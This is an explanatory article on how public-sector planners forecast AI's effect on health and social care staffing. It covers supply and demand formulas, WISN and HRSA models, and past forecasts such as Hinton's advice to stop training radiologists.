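# How public-sector planners can forecast the effect of AI on the health and social care workforce

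## How care staffing is forecast and where AI enters the calculation

Health and social care workforce planners try to work out how many doctors, nurses, care workers and social workers a country will need some years from now, and to have them trained and in post by then. They decide, or advise on, how many training places to fund and how many staff to recruit at home and abroad. They also set the budget for pay and staffing norms, such as the number of patients per nurse on a ward. AI complicates all of these decisions because it may change how much work a given number of staff can do.

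### Who plans, and why mistakes last

*Approaches and Components of Health Workforce Planning Models* (Bosak, Yazdani and Ayati, 2023) describes planning as mainly the health ministry's job, but the ministry rarely controls all the decisions involved. *Development of an interactive model for planning the care workforce for Alberta* (Bloom, Duckett and Robertson, 2012) describes a typical division of control. Alberta Health Services, a public body, ran most care in the Canadian province, but universities and colleges decided how many nursing students to admit, and the ministry that funded higher education had the most influence on them. In the early 2010s, Australia had a national agency that made projections for the federal and state governments. England's government publishes national workforce plans, and the Netherlands recalculates its training needs every few years.

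In the United States, no single body sets student numbers. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), runs the Health Workforce Simulation Model (HWSM) and publishes the results for states, colleges and students to use or ignore. In poorer countries, the finance ministry often makes the final decision. *The implementation of the Workforce Indicators of Staffing Needs (WISN) method* (Mabunda, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened in six Asian countries after they calculated their staffing needs with this World Health Organization (WHO) method. Only India had approved money for the extra staff.

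These decisions are hard to correct because it can take years to turn a funded training place into a qualified worker. In England, a care worker can start after a few weeks of induction, while a nurse takes three to four years, most of it spent on a three-year degree. A GP takes ten or eleven years, made up of five or six years of medical school, two foundation years and three years of GP training. A hospital specialist usually takes 12 to 16 years. Lee, Crettenden and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for health workforce projection model*, reviewed 40 projection models and found a median horizon of 15 years, about as long as it takes to train a surgeon.

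Suppose a government expects AI to save GPs much of their time and cuts the GP training intake by 200 a year. For ten years the cut has no effect on the number of GPs, since everyone who qualifies in that time started before it. After five reduced intakes, the government sees that AI is not saving the expected time and restores the old number. It will still be 1,000 GPs short by year 15. To make up the loss, it must train more GPs each year than it did before the cut and wait another decade, or recruit from abroad. If it instead underestimates how much time AI will save, it will have paid to train doctors it has no posts for.

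A shortage should eventually raise wages and draw people in. HRSA's *XIII. HWSM Validation, Strengths and Limitations, and Improvement* (2025) accepts that market forces tend to ease severe imbalances, but cautions against relying on them alone because training takes years to adjust. *How evidence-based workforce planning in Australia is informing policy development* (Crettenden, McCarty and colleagues, 2014) describes the "boom and bust cycles" that Australia's planners had seen in the supply of staff. The problem is milder for care workers, because a wrong forecast can be corrected within months if the pay is good enough to attract people.

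### The supply side

Every one of the 40 models that Lee and colleagues reviewed contains a stock-and-flow model, which projects staff numbers from those already in post:

next year's staff = this year's staff + joiners − leavers

Planners count staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one full-time worker's hours, so the FTE count can be higher or lower than the number of people. HRSA (2025) sets one FTE at 40 hours a week and converts about 36,600 American hospitalists (here, doctors trained in primary care who work in hospitals) into 40,710 FTE, because most of them work more than 40 hours. For nurses, the FTE count is often lower than the number of people.

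The Alberta figures make a small worked example. At the end of 2009 Alberta Health Services had funded posts for 14,653 FTE registered nurses, and for simplicity all of them can count as filled. About 4.5% of nurses left each year, which is 659 FTE. The province produced 1,582 nursing graduates and kept 70% of them, so 1,107 people joined. In 2008 only 41% of Alberta's registered nurses worked full time, so assume that the average new nurse works 0.7 FTE. The joiners then bring 775 FTE:

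14,653 + 775 − 659 = 14,769 FTE

The workforce grows by 116 FTE, or 0.8%. The planners expected demand to grow by 375 FTE, or 2.56%, that year, so the province falls about 260 FTE further behind. A planner who counted the 1,107 graduates as 1,107 FTE would have found a small surplus instead. In Bloom and colleagues' model, each year's unfilled posts carried over into the next, and the shortfall grew from 88 nurses in 2010 to more than 8,600 in 2020 if nothing changed.

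Larger models track the same flows in more detail. The Australian model moved staff through five-year age groups, separately for men and women. The American model simulates individual workers' careers year by year, and HRSA uses it to test what happens if 10% more or fewer people graduate, or if everyone over 50 retires two years earlier or later. It also has to allow for people who train for a job and never do it. For example, far more Americans qualify as school counsellors each year than the growth in school counselling jobs would suggest. AI could also alter these flows by making a job more bearable or by putting students off a specialty, but most of its expected effect is on the demand for staff.

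### The demand side

The basic formula for demand is also short:

FTE needed = volume of care × standard time per case ÷ working time per FTE

WHO's method, Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN), applies this principle almost directly. Peter Shipp wrote the first manual, which WHO published in 1998. Businesses had long used the principle, according to WHO's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition*. Joarder, Tune and colleagues (2020) applied the method to four subdistrict hospitals in Bangladesh in *Assessment of staffing needs for physicians and nurses at Upazila health complexes*, and their steps show how it works.

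The calculation started with 312 working days a year (six days a week for 52 weeks) and subtracted 20 public holidays, 20 days of casual leave and the average earned leave for each staff group. If earned leave is 12 days (a figure chosen here to give round numbers), 260 days remain, or 1,560 hours at six hours a day. The time standard for an outpatient visit was 10 minutes, so a doctor who did nothing else could see 9,360 outpatients a year, and a hospital with 46,800 visits a year would need five doctors.

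WISN adds doctors' other work in two ways. Support work that everyone in the group does, such as record keeping and meetings, counts as a percentage of working time. If it takes 20%, WISN multiplies the five doctors by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.20), or 1.25, and gets 6.25. Work that only some people do, such as drawing up rosters, is added in hours. If it takes 156 hours a year, it adds another 0.1, so the hospital needs 6.35 FTE doctors. With three doctors in post, its WISN ratio (actual staff divided by required staff) would be 0.47. The real ratios in Bangladesh were 0.43 for doctors and 0.69 for nurses.

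The multiplier for support work is not linear, so the effect of AI on staffing depends on how much time support work takes to begin with. Joarder and colleagues found that support activities took half of the nurses' time. If all of that time counts as an allowance, the multiplier is 2, and each hour of nursing care requires two hours of a nurse's time. Software that cut the support share from 50% to 40% would reduce the multiplier to 1.67 and the staff requirement by a sixth. The same ten-point cut from a starting share of 20% would reduce the staff requirement by a ninth.

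WISN's weak point is its estimates of how long tasks take. In Bangladesh, observers watched each staff member for two 45-minute periods. In interviews, two experts then settled the time standards for doctors and seven settled those for nurses. Mabunda and colleagues report that none of the six countries they studied had ready-made time standards, that actual times varied widely with experience and equipment, and that no standards existed for tasks that team members share. If an AI tool saves one minute of a ten-minute visit, that saving may well be smaller than the error in the ten-minute estimate.

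HRSA's simulation model derives demand from a staffing ratio instead of measured task times. The ratio is the amount of care the whole country is expected to use in the starting year, divided by the number of FTE staff who provide it. Future demand for staff is projected use divided by that ratio. In an invented example, 250 million visits and 100,000 FTE doctors give 2,500 visits per FTE, so 275 million visits would require 110,000 FTE. This is the basic formula with time per visit included implicitly in the ratio. At 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, 2,500 visits a year means about 50 minutes per visit, including notes, phone calls, teaching and all other work. An AI tool that saved one minute of typing per visit would lower projected demand by 2%, but only if someone changed the ratio by hand.

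### Current use or health need

Both methods need an estimate of the volume of care, which planners can base on what people use now or on what their health requires. A use-based forecast applies today's rates of visits and hospital days, by age and sex, to the future population. Crettenden and colleagues chose this approach for Australia and stated that it makes no assumption about unmet demand. A need-based forecast estimates how many people have a condition, what care they should get, and how many staff that care takes.

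Estimates of how common each approach is differ. Lee and colleagues found needs-based elements in 25 of their 40 models, while Bosak and colleagues, using different selection rules, found them in three of 20. Both approaches have known faults. Use-based forecasts carry forward a system's current problems, including overuse. Needs-based forecasts rely on data about how common diseases are, so they tend to cover one condition at a time, and somebody has to decide what counts as a need. Batenburg and Williams (2026) take this last point quite far in *Bridging Methods in Health Workforce Planning*, arguing that if a government declared a good part of current care to be of low value and stopped paying for it, the staff shortage would, by definition, shrink at once.

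The US model bases demand on the care people use, and sets demand equal to supply in the starting year unless there is a figure for an existing shortfall. For physicians, the corrections for shortfall came to 0.8%, or 7,799 FTE, which HRSA calls conservative. HRSA also publishes need-based variants for mental health and addiction staff. Its *Health Workforce Projections Dashboard* raises demand by 10.2% to cover adults with mental illness and adolescents with major depression who go without care, and by 19.1% when substance abuse is included.

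Whether planners base demand on current use or estimated need can determine whether a forecast that includes AI shows a surplus or a shortage of staff. If a tool cuts the time per mental health case by 10%, a service with 100 staff needs only 90 to meet current use. Under the higher estimate of need, it requires 119.1 × 0.9, or about 107, so it is still short of staff and can use the time saved to meet unmet need.

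### Four places where AI enters

*A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* observes that nursing researchers have so far used AI in staffing mostly as a forecasting tool, to better estimate how many nurses a unit needs. A planner also has to forecast how AI changes the work itself. Those changes can enter the demand formula in four places, and neither of the two methods has an obvious way to include all four.

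| Where AI enters | In WISN | In the US model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Minutes per activity; share of time for support work | Inside the staffing ratio |
| Who may do the case | Separate sums for each staff group | Separate ratio for each occupation |
| Volume of care | Yearly service statistics | Projected visits and hospital days |
| New checking work | A further support activity, if someone measures it | Inside the staffing ratio |

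Time per case gets the most attention, and small changes in it can have large effects. Bloom and colleagues cite a simulation of nursing in several Canadian provinces in which avoiding a shortage required 2,975 extra training places a year, but only 825 if productivity grew by an additional half a percent a year. The difference is so large because productivity growth applies to the whole workforce, while training places only add new staff. In the Alberta example, half a percent of the workforce is 73 FTE, more than a quarter of that year's gap of 260. A small assumption about AI can therefore determine the size of a training budget. Yet planners have often used a productivity figure without deriving it from anything. The Australian projections tested a "notional" 5% cut in demand to represent the combined effect of new technology, new staff roles and new ways of organising care.

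AI may also change which staff can treat a patient. A nurse with good diagnostic software might take on patients who now see a doctor, which would move FTE from one staff group to another but might not reduce the total. Most models handle this badly because they treat each profession separately. Lee and colleagues found five skill-mix models among their 40, and Bosak and colleagues found one among 20. The Alberta model was an exception because it included registered nurses, practical nurses and health care aides in one calculation. Batenburg and Williams expect professional boundaries to slow any transfer of work, drawing on the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who described professions as constantly defending the tasks they regard as their own.

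An AI tool can increase the volume of care by making a service faster, cheaper or easier to get, an effect called induced demand. Volume may also be rising for other reasons and absorb the staff time AI saves. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* models radiologists' work task by task and concludes that growth in scanning will probably offset the gains from AI, so the need for radiologists will keep growing over the next five years, but more slowly.

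Last comes work that did not exist before. Oversight time is the staff time that goes on checking AI output, correcting it and monitoring the system. Some of it grows with the number of cases and some does not, since a hospital must monitor a tool whether it handles a thousand cases or a million. With this term added, the formula for each staff group becomes:

FTE needed = (volume of care × time per case + oversight time) ÷ working time per FTE

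Here "time per case" excludes checking, so that planners do not count it twice. A tool that takes three minutes off a ten-minute task but needs one minute of review saves two minutes overall.

People who expect AI to save large numbers of staff tend to focus on the formula's terms for time per case and the transfer of tasks, while people who doubt it tend to focus on volume and checking. Official models have not resolved this disagreement. HRSA lists AI among the trends that a model built on past data might miss, and describes what it could do for diagnosis, administration and monitoring at home, but gives no figures for these effects and does not mention oversight time. Its model's baseline assumes that the care patterns of 2018 to 2022, before generative AI was in wide use, will continue to 2038.

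### Assistance and substitution

AI can lower the staff requirement through assistance or substitution. Assistance shortens the time per case in the formula, but a worker still does or signs off each case. Substitution reduces the volume of cases that staff must handle, because some cases or tasks no longer need a worker.

A service that handles 60,000 cases a year at an average of ten minutes each needs 10,000 hours of staff time. Assistance that saves two minutes on every case cuts this to 8,000 hours. Substitution, in which software handles a fifth of the cases alone, saves as much only if those 12,000 cases also average ten minutes. The cases that software can safely handle alone are likely to be the easy ones, which take less time. If they average five minutes, substitution saves only 1,000 hours, and the cases left for staff average 11 minutes 15 seconds. A planner who still allows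 ten minutes per case will then hire too few people.

When AI assists staff, the time per case cannot fall below what a responsible person needs to read and sign off the output, however good the software gets. Substitution has no such minimum, so the largest forecasts of savings usually depend on it, but unlike assistance it needs regulators, insurers and patients to agree. The formula is a poor guide to the effect of either on work that consists of being present, such as a night shift in a care home, where someone must be awake however often residents call.

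### What planners do not know about tasks

To quantify any of this, a planner has to know how staff spend their time, and data on that are thin. Batenburg and Williams find that European countries have reasonable statistics on the supply of doctors and nurses, covering how many are licensed and practising, how many join from training or from abroad, and how many leave. Information on skill mix, the division of tasks and how both relate to the services people need is "fragmented and incomplete". The standard international comparison is still the number of doctors and nurses per head of population, which leaves out pharmacists, physiotherapists and healthcare assistants. Assistants are especially hard to compare because their training and entry rules differ so much between countries.

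Skills surveys are of limited use to planners. In an international survey from 2011 and 2012, half of the doctors and 40% of the nurses said they lacked the skills for some of their tasks, and 70% to 80% said they were overqualified for some. In a 2010 European survey about the job as a whole, the figures were much lower, between 17% and 28%. Neither survey recorded which skills were in question, so planners can't use them to decide which tasks to hand to software or to a colleague.

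The American data have similar gaps. HRSA reports that it lacks data on how far professions with overlapping roles, such as doctors and advanced practice nurses, can substitute for one another. For long-term care, which includes home health aides and personal care aides, HRSA projects demand but not supply, because people enter and leave these jobs too easily, and by too many routes, for anyone to count them well.

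The best example from Batenburg and Williams is a yearly Dutch survey, representative of the country's 4,600 general practices, that records how many people work in each of about ten roles and for how many hours. Planners can use these data to see a practice shift work from doctors to nurses and assistants over time. To estimate how AI would change those hours, they also need to know which tasks fill them.

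## What happened to earlier forecasts, from 1970 to the prediction about radiologists

Forecasters have been predicting how computers will affect medical work since at least 1970, mostly without the task data that planners still lack. Enough of their deadlines have passed to compare their predictions with what happened and see which term of the demand formula they got wrong.

### A revolution due by 2000

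In *Medicine and the Computer* (1970), William Schwartz, a professor of medicine at Tufts University in Boston, predicted that by 2000 computers would support doctors' intellectual work, in some cases largely replace it, and so fundamentally change the problem of medical staffing. Peter Szolovits, an MIT computer scientist who met Schwartz in 1974, writes in *AI for the M.D.* (2019) that Schwartz also expected medical schools to shift their teaching towards the social and psychological side of care and to attract students interested in it.

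In 2000, Szolovits phoned Schwartz to tease him that basically none of this had happened. Szolovits told the story in a talk that van de Nieuwenhuijzen reports in *Data without pizza #3*.

Schwartz reviewed his own forecast about halfway to its deadline of 2000. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) conceded that few programs, if any, were working as consultants to doctors, and explained why. The first programs used flow charts and decision analysis, and had little practical value outside very narrow areas. The next systems used if-then rules. These worked well for finding faults in telephone lines, where a missed fault does little harm, but internal medicine was too broad to write down as rules, and each new rule could interfere with the old ones. Programs that matched a patient's findings with stored profiles of diseases could not follow an illness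 as it developed. Later programs reasoned about causes inside the body, but were impractically slow when they went through simple cases in full detail. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits no longer talked about replacing doctors, but they still thought that programs which could "greatly assist" them were possible by 2000.

Schwartz was wrong about time per case in the demand formula, because the software that was supposed to shorten diagnostic work did not exist. Slow science was only part of the reason early forecasts failed. In 1974 Szolovits predicted that comprehensive electronic medical records would arrive by 1983, and by his own account he was wrong by 30 years. Electronic records did not depend on a breakthrough in AI, but hospitals had to buy them, connect them and get staff to use them.

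### The surplus of doctors that did not arrive

One of the best-known errors in workforce planning was a forecast that the United States would have too many doctors. In 1976 the US health secretary chartered the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC) to review how many doctors the country was training. *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy* recounts that the committee's final report, in September 1980, forecast 70,000 more doctors than the country needed in 1990 and 145,000 more in 2000. The committee expected 643,000 doctors in 2000, so it must have thought that about 498,000 would be enough. It advised medical schools to cut their entering classes by 17%, according to *GMENAC*, a history of the episode by the consultancy Health Capital.

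No surplus on that scale appeared. The Graham Center, an American research centre for family medicine, found that GMENAC's supply projection came within 5% of the actual number of doctors caring for patients in 2000. Five per cent of 643,000 is about 32,000, which cannot account for a missing surplus of 145,000, so most of the error must lie in the estimate of how many doctors the country would need. For that estimate, GMENAC had combined its models with professional judgment, which is the usual weak point of need-based forecasts. If the United States had work for nearly all its doctors in 2000, the committee had underestimated demand by about a fifth, even though no new technology had complicated the forecast.

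Later forecasters also disagreed. California Healthline's *Physician Surplus* reports that 1990s estimates of the physician surplus in 2000 ranged from 31,000 to 165,000, with a federal agency at 73,000 and a federal advisory council at 80,000. Richard Cooper, who produced the lowest figure, thought it too small to justify any change in training. In 1988, Ernest Schloss had even argued in *Beyond GMENAC* that demographic, social and economic changes could produce a shortage by 2010.

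The forecast may have done some damage before it proved wrong. Health Capital's *The Aftermath of GMENAC* links it to lower federal funding for medical education and a fall in enrolment, although other reports had supported the same advice. The Graham Center recommends avoiding claims of shortage or surplus in forecasts that extend even moderately far ahead. Planners who have to set a training intake can't follow this recommendation, since any number they choose implies a forecast.

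### England's Topol Review

In 2019 a review for England's health service returned to Schwartz's theme. Led by the American cardiologist Eric Topol, it examined how genomics, digital medicine and AI would change the work of NHS staff over the following 20 years. The Topol Review expected nine in ten NHS jobs to require some digital skills by the end of that period. It hoped AI would give clinicians more time with their patients, which is also the argument of Topol's book *Deep Medicine*, published the same year. In his review of the book, Szolovits noted the resemblance to Schwartz's hopes and warned that economic and administrative forces had frustrated earlier visionaries.

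The Topol Review's forecast is hard to check because it runs to 2039 and predicts more time with patients rather than a number of staff. The forecast assumes that AI will shorten the time each case takes and that the NHS will spend the saved time on care, in which case the need for staff would not fall at all. It may prove right, but planners cannot use it to work out how many people to train. Szolovits wrote in 2019 that most of AI's successes in health care had come from interpreting images, so any extra time should appear first in radiology.

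### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

The most famous forecast about AI and medical jobs is also about radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he called this "completely obvious" and compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Hinton said people should "stop training radiologists now" (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*). Many specialists in medical computing also expected algorithms to take over the work of radiologists and pathologists within years, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care*.

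Hinton made a technical claim about reading images and drew a conclusion from it about how many radiologists to train. The conclusion follows only if reading images is nearly the whole job, the number of scans stays roughly the same, and hospitals are free to let software read scans alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he now expected radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient. This keeps the technical claim but drops the advice about training, which was the part that mattered to planners.

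### American radiologists since 2016

The number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. The American College of Radiology (ACR) gives a larger figure, 17.3% for 2014 to 2023. The two figures cover different periods and may not count the same people.

Employers want more radiologists. In May 2026 they had 7,469 open job advertisements, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. That is about one advertisement for every five radiologists who treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, although advertisements can overlap and not all are for full-time posts. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The American College of Radiology (ACR) adds that training posts continue to increase, and that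 imaging has grown faster than the number of radiologists.

Supply would have grown faster if fewer radiologists had left. The share who stopped practising each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.0% in 2019, before the pandemic, and to 2.5% in 2022. The ACR tentatively attributes these departures to burnout. Although the total number of radiologists grew, the number who work mainly with children fell from 2,190 in 2016 to 2,032 in 2023.

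### British radiologists and their College's forecasts

The newest British figures come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, which covers every department in the UK. At the end of 2025 the NHS had 4,396 FTE consultant radiologists in permanent posts and another 466 working as locums. The number in permanent posts grew by 4.3% in the last year and by an average of 3.9% a year since 2020. Over the same five years the number of complex scans, mostly CT and MRI, grew by an average of 5.9% a year. The low level of routine scanning during the pandemic may inflate that average, but the latest yearly increase in England was 9%.

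Hinton's prediction does not seem to have put young doctors off radiology. The UK has 2,137 radiology trainees, and their number has grown by about 5% a year. The number of applicants for each first-year post rose from about four in 2013 to 11 in 2025.

The College puts the shortage of consultants at 32%, or 2,313 FTE, and expects it to reach 40% by 2030. Even so, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, twice the share of the year before, and only 70% of the doctors who finished their training in 2024 had become consultants within a year. The College bases its shortage figure on how many radiologists it thinks patients need, but hospitals hire only as many as their budgets allow. Hospitals covered some of the gap by sending scans to outside companies, paying overtime and hiring temporary staff. This cost £362 million in 2025, enough to pay 3,033 full-time consultants.

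The Royal College of Radiologists speaks for a profession that wants more posts, and its forecasts have been wrong too. It once warned of a 44% shortage, or 3,613 consultants, by 2025, according to Clinical Services Journal's *NHS needs thousands more radiologists to keep patients safe*. The actual shortage was 1,300 consultants lower. Some of the difference may come from a change in the College's method. The warning also assumed that nothing would be done, but the NHS added 808 FTE radiologists in five years. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology census reveals true scale of staff shortages in U.K.* reported a forecast of 39% for 2026, and the College's *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census* forecast 39% for 2029. The College has kept forecasting a shortage of about 40% a few years ahead, while the measured shortage was 29% in 2024 and 32% in 2025.

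### Why radiologists are still in demand

People who have looked back at Hinton's prediction give several reasons it failed: reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, the number of scans grew, the software could do only narrow tasks, and law and payment rules required a human reader. All of these are true, but some explain much more of the failure than others, and some could soon stop being true.

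**Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.** The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that consultants spend 48% of their time reporting on scans, including reporting alongside trainees. They spend another 16% in meetings where specialists discuss patients, and 10% advising other doctors and checking their requests for scans. The rest is mostly teaching and professional development. Herpfer argues that when software speeds up the reading, radiologists give more time to their other work.

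This explains why AI would not abolish the profession, but it protects radiologists' jobs less than it seems to. The College's figures imply that the UK needs about 7,200 FTE consultants. If AI removed two thirds of reporting time and nothing else changed, the requirement would fall by 32%, to roughly the number now in post, which would end the shortage. If it removed all reporting time, the UK would have over 1,100 more consultants than it needed. Software could also do some of the other half of the job, since preparing for meetings and checking scan requests are also largely work with text and images. Procedures that a radiologist performs by hand, such as removing a clot from a patient's brain, are less exposed.

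The number of scans grew partly because the population aged, but a good deal of the growth comes from the way doctors use scanners. The number of CT scans ordered by English emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while visits per head stayed the same. Eric Christensen, research director of the Neiman Health Policy Institute, which is linked to the American College of Radiology, told Issue Number One, a journalism-school publication in New York, that a busy emergency doctor finds it easier to send a patient for a scan than to do a full examination.

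As a rough calculation, suppose that in 2020 AI had halved the time British radiologists spend on reporting. Their total workload would have fallen by 24%. If all their other work grows in step with the number of scans, growth of 5.9% a year would use up that saving in under five years. If the other work does not grow at all, it would take about 12 years. Even with such a good tool, the NHS would eventually have needed more radiologists again.

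Better models will not necessarily stop this growth and could speed it up through induced demand. Growth is more likely to slow if health services refuse unnecessary requests, as the College wants them to.

**The software was narrow.** A program may find small lung nodules very well, but somebody still has to look at the rest of the scan. In 2016 only 25 AI products for radiology were on the US market, according to Issue Number One. Regulators approved 253 more in the last year, yet only about 30% of American radiologists routinely used AI in their work in 2025. Saving labour is not always the aim. Prashant Warier, the founder of Qure.ai, which makes such software, told the publication that his company offers earlier diagnosis more than a lighter workload.

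British departments have gone further in adopting the tools but report little saving in staff time. Three quarters of them use AI in some form, and 58% use it to help interpret images. Among those that do, 73% say it has made no difference to workload, 15% say it has increased it, and 13% say it has reduced it. These figures reflect the impressions of the doctors who run the departments. They cover a single year, and some of the tools were new. Still, if AI were already saving a large part of reporting time, more of these doctors would surely have noticed.

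Better models weaken this explanation more directly than any of the others. Software that drafts the whole report is a broader tool than a nodule detector. In the Royal College of Radiologists' survey, only 11% of British departments use it, but 24% of those say it has cut their workload, the highest share for any type of AI. A planner who judges broader tools by the record of narrow ones may underestimate the effect of AI, whereas Hinton overestimated it.

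**Law and payment rules require a human reader.** Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for poorer Americans, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed doctor does the final read. It is also unclear who would be responsible if software missed a diagnosis. These rules stop AI from replacing radiologists, but not from helping them. A radiologist can meet the rules by spending two minutes confirming a good AI draft instead of ten minutes starting from nothing. The rules therefore can't explain why so few British departments that use AI have seen their workload fall.

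Payment rules would start to matter once software could safely read some scans without help. Hospitals and insurers would then have a strong financial reason to ask for new rules, and a government can rewrite a payment rule in much less time than it takes to train a radiologist.

The growth in scans and the weakness of the tools explain most of what has happened since 2016. There is little evidence yet of how much the payment rules and the variety of the job matter, because no software has done much to test either.

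### Projections to 2055

A training intake affects the workforce for decades, so some researchers try to forecast that far ahead. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a stock-and-flow model, built for the Neiman Institute, that starts from the 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023. The number who join depends on the number of training posts, and the number who leave depends on years in practice. If training posts stay at their 2024 level, the model projects 47,119 radiologists in 2055, an increase of 25.7%. If the posts keep growing, it projects 52,591, an increase of 40.3%. Using departure rates from before the pandemic instead of after it changes the 2055 projection by 3,116 radiologists.

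According to the ACR, a companion study projects that by 2055 the use of scans will rise by between 17% for MRI and 25% for CT. The ACR also says that the number of radiologists will grow by 20.9% if departures continue at their post-pandemic rate and training posts do not increase. Because that growth falls within the range for scans, the ACR concludes that today's shortage will stay about the same.

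Many radiologists doubted this projection, Radiology Business reported in *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*. Ned Holman, who practises in Alaska, objected that nobody knows which technologies will arise in 30 years or how the law will change. Ben White, a neuroradiologist in Texas, called the exercise "a fool's errand" and recalled that several predictions from the past 30 years had been comically wrong. He also thought it odd to assume that AI would change nothing.

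Christensen agreed that the criticism was fair, but pointed out that his critics had offered no alternative. He said he wanted to show how much the "big rocks" matter (departures, training posts and current patterns of use), and the model's results for those are useful whatever effect AI has.

He has a point about supply. A planner can use his model to see how much an extra training post or a higher departure rate would change supply in 2055, and those results do not depend on anyone's view of AI. The conclusion that the shortage will persist is much less certain, because it also requires the demand figures to be right. An increase of 25% by 2055 is less than 1% a year, while complex scans in the UK have been growing fast enough to increase by that much in four years. The countries and the types of scan differ, but White had warned that rising use per patient could make a big difference.

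AI could push the result just as far the other way, turning a lasting shortage into a large surplus. If the United States had the right number of radiologists in 2023, demand for scans rises by 25% by 2055, and each radiologist handles a modest 1% more scans every year, the country would need about 34,000 radiologists in 2055. That is some 13,000 fewer than the lower of the two supply projections.

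### Three futures for 2035

The Neiman projections do not include the effects of AI. Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) focus on these effects in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*. Each separately wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035, using the same template. They then compared the results, but did not try to agree on how AI would affect the job.

Amine Korchi, a neuroradiologist, expects the profession to grow. He expects AI to speed up the work, make the first detections and draw more information out of each scan, so that demand for imaging rises faster than each radiologist's output. Jan Beger, who works for the equipment maker GE HealthCare, accepts much of this but expects fewer radiologists, because each will produce more. Those who remain would have a harder job, because software would deal with routine scans before radiologists saw them, leaving the ambiguous,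 rare or high-stakes ones. They would also be accountable for AI reports validated under their names.

Christoph Agten, a musculoskeletal radiologist, expects the profession to split into three groups. A small group of highly paid subspecialists would take the most complex cases and govern the AI systems. Others would do hands-on work, such as ultrasound and guiding needles. A large remote workforce would check AI output at high volume, for little more than a trainee's pay. The paper is inconsistent about the effect on headcount. Its summary table lists a fall, but the text says the total may not shrink dramatically.

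Korchi and Beger disagree about whether the number of cases will grow faster than the time per case falls. Agten is mainly concerned with who does the work, which a single headcount figure for radiologists would not show. This matters for training places because a doctor who audits AI reports all day may not need as long a training as one who handles the cases that AI cannot.

There is little evidence for choosing between these versions. Beger and colleagues cite two breast screening trials in which AI cut human reading by 44% and 46%. They count the trials as support for Beger's version but accept that they don't show what will happen to headcount, since a health service can use the saved time to employ fewer people or to screen more. Agten's version has the least direct support, because no health system yet uses AI to report on its own at the scale he describes.

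Readers who commented online objected that digital image archives and voice recognition had also been expected to save radiologists' time, but radiologists had used that time to read more scans. Others pointed out that European law currently requires human oversight. Commenters who worked with AI every day leaned towards the two less optimistic versions, but a few dozen LinkedIn comments are weak evidence. GE HealthCare sells imaging AI, Korchi owns shares in 15 health and technology companies, and Agten declares no conflicts of interest.

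The paper advises planners to prepare for a range of outcomes, which seems right. It also says that AI breaks the old link between the number of scans and the number of radiologists, but there is little sign of that so far. The number of scans in the UK has grown faster than the number of radiologists since 2020, but the NHS managed the gap through outsourcing, overtime and delays. More than a million imaging studies in 2024/25 missed the 28-day reporting target.

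### What one failed prediction tells a planner

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz: computers take on much of doctors' thinking | 2000 | Almost none of it by then | Time per case |
| GMENAC: 145,000 surplus doctors | 2000 | No surplus on that scale | Need for care |
| Topol Review: more time with patients | 2039 | Not due; few signs of it in UK radiology | Gave no staffing number to test |
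| Hinton: stop training radiologists | 2021 to 2026 | More radiologists, higher pay, a shortage | Time per case and volume |
| Royal College of Radiologists: 44% shortage | 2025 | 32% | Unclear, as the method changed |

Forecasts have erred towards both surplus and shortage, so a planner can't correct the next one by adjusting it in a fixed direction. The table gives some reason to distrust any forecast that estimates time per case but not changes in the number of cases. GMENAC's forecast was off by about a fifth of total demand in a period when computers did very little for doctors, and an error of that size could outweigh the effect of a fairly successful AI tool.

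It is also a mistake to infer how many people a country should train directly from what a machine can do. Hinton knew more about neural networks than almost anyone, but a staffing forecast also depends on emergency departments, payment rules and how radiologists spend their time. Readers can make the same mistake with Frey and Osborne's much-quoted estimates of which occupations computers could take over, by assuming that a job will disappear because a computer can do its tasks.

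If the UK had followed his advice and stopped taking on radiology trainees in 2017, it would have ended up with an estimated 600 to 700 fewer NHS consultants, which is most of the growth the NHS achieved from 2020 to 2025. Judging by the recent growth in trainee numbers, about 290 people a year started radiology training in the late 2010s. Training takes 5.8 years on average, so three years' intake would have been missing by the end of 2025, and between 70% and 78% of those who finish become NHS consultants within a few years. If the government had then reopened training in 2026, the first new consultants would have arrived in about 2032.

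The shortage extends to the rest of the imaging team. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists, the people who operate the scanners, than a labour market of its size would normally have, according to O'Donnell and Jones, who both run training programmes in the region. Software that reads scans does not help a technologist position a patient, and if it leads doctors to order more scans, it adds to the technologist's work. A forecast that covers only the job AI most obviously affects will miss this.

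AI may still change the need for radiologists. Hinton's outer deadline fell only this year, and for most of the decade each tool on sale could do only one small part of the reading. A forecast can also be right about the direction of change but wrong about when it will happen. Anyone who dismissed Schwartz's forecast in 2000 would have been badly prepared for the AI of the 2020s.

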